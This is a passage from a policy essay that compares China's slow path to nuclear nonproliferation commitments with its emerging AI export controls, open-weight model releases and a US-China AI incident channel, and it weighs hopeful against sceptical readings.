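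National advantage is at least as important a motive. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the same draft covers solar panel technology, which has nothing to do with losing control of AI. It quotes a Chinese professor who said the list would prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. China's early nuclear exporters needed the money, so they had little reason to want controls. China's AI controls protect a lead as well as public safety, which may be why they have come sooner.

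The rules have large exemptions. Companies may release models as open source under an automatic licence, and the rules do not apply to technology already public. Foreigners may use a restricted Chinese model over the internet without an export licence, though installing one on servers abroad would normally require permission. The ministry promised to make exports easier for some cooperation between WAICO members, which include Pakistan.

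AI differs most from uranium in that a company can release a model openly. If Khan's account is right, China had to ship Pakistan 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which could be used only once. Chen and Gu (2026) report with pride in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* that in 2026 a Chinese company released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download. Users can copy such a model without limit, and its maker cannot recall it. The bomb design that China gave Pakistan is a better comparison than the uranium, since Khan copied it and sold it to Libya. Export controls could stop a company from secretly giving a model to one buyer, but they do little if the company is free to publish it.

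### How long it took

Change was slow in the nuclear case. The last column of the table shows when each interval would end if it began in December 2026. These dates only illustrate how long each interval was.

| Interval | Length | Would end |
|---|---|---|
| NPT opens for signature to China's accession | 23 years 8 months | August 2050 |
| Zhao's pledge in Washington to accession | 8 years 2 months | February 2035 |
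| Accession to China's first nuclear export regulations | 5 years 6 months | June 2032 |
| Start of the debate in Beijing to accession | Just over 4 years | Early 2031 |
| First American draft of the NPT to identical US and Soviet texts | 2 years | December 2028 |

Whether this is too slow depends on how quickly AI improves. In September 2026 Guo, of China's Foreign Ministry, said that AI was developing "at an incredible speed", according to Xinhua. If AI came to match human experts at most work within two years, even the time Washington and Moscow took to agree on most of a text would be too long.

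China took 13 years 8 months to get from Zhao's pledge to its first nuclear export regulations. If a similar process for AI began in December 2026 and took as long, it would end in August 2040. That would be soon enough only if the most dangerous systems did not arrive before then, so slower progress in AI would leave more time for the process.

The long intervals partly reflect China's circumstances, since it had no serious interest in joining the NPT for the first decade after 1968. When China wanted to, it could act quickly. It announced that it would join less than ten weeks after France did, and its new AI organisation went from proposal to signature in under a year. But joining the NPT needed little new law or machinery, and the AI organisation also required little of China. A treaty with inspections would take longer to negotiate, and China has still not ratified the test ban, its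 closest example of such a treaty, after thirty years.

### The hopeful and sceptical readings

Statements on AI risk by Xi and other senior officials, collected in the July 2026 edition of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, support a hopeful reading. In 1968, China treated warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons as a superpower trick. Its current language on AI is more like its language on nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s, after it had disowned proliferation but before it joined the treaty. China has also agreed to talk to Washington about incidents and has begun writing export controls, both without the pressure of an AI treaty.

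Sceptics can answer that governments find it easy to approve of safety in general. The Asia Society reports that Chinese AI companies mostly treat safety as regulatory compliance, and that regulators worry more about politically sensitive content than about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. China's proposals do not provide for inspecting or limiting its own most advanced models. Its preferred forums, the UN and WAICO, give a large role to countries that have no such models and are unlikely to press China to accept inspections or limits.

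The nuclear record partly supports both sides. Zhao's 1984 toast was the start of a real change in policy, so it would be a mistake to dismiss official statements. But Chinese scientists were at Kahuta that year, and China's promises became more reliable only as other governments made them specific and monitored its exports. The sceptical reading fits the present evidence better, because China has not yet accepted a commitment on AI that would require it to give up much.

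The incident channel could provide such evidence fairly soon. So far, the two governments describe even their September talks in slightly different terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), while Xinhua's list of the results uses only "AI". If Beijing put its reporting duties in writing and promptly told Washington about a dangerous failure of a Chinese model, it would accept more exposure than the NPT ever required.
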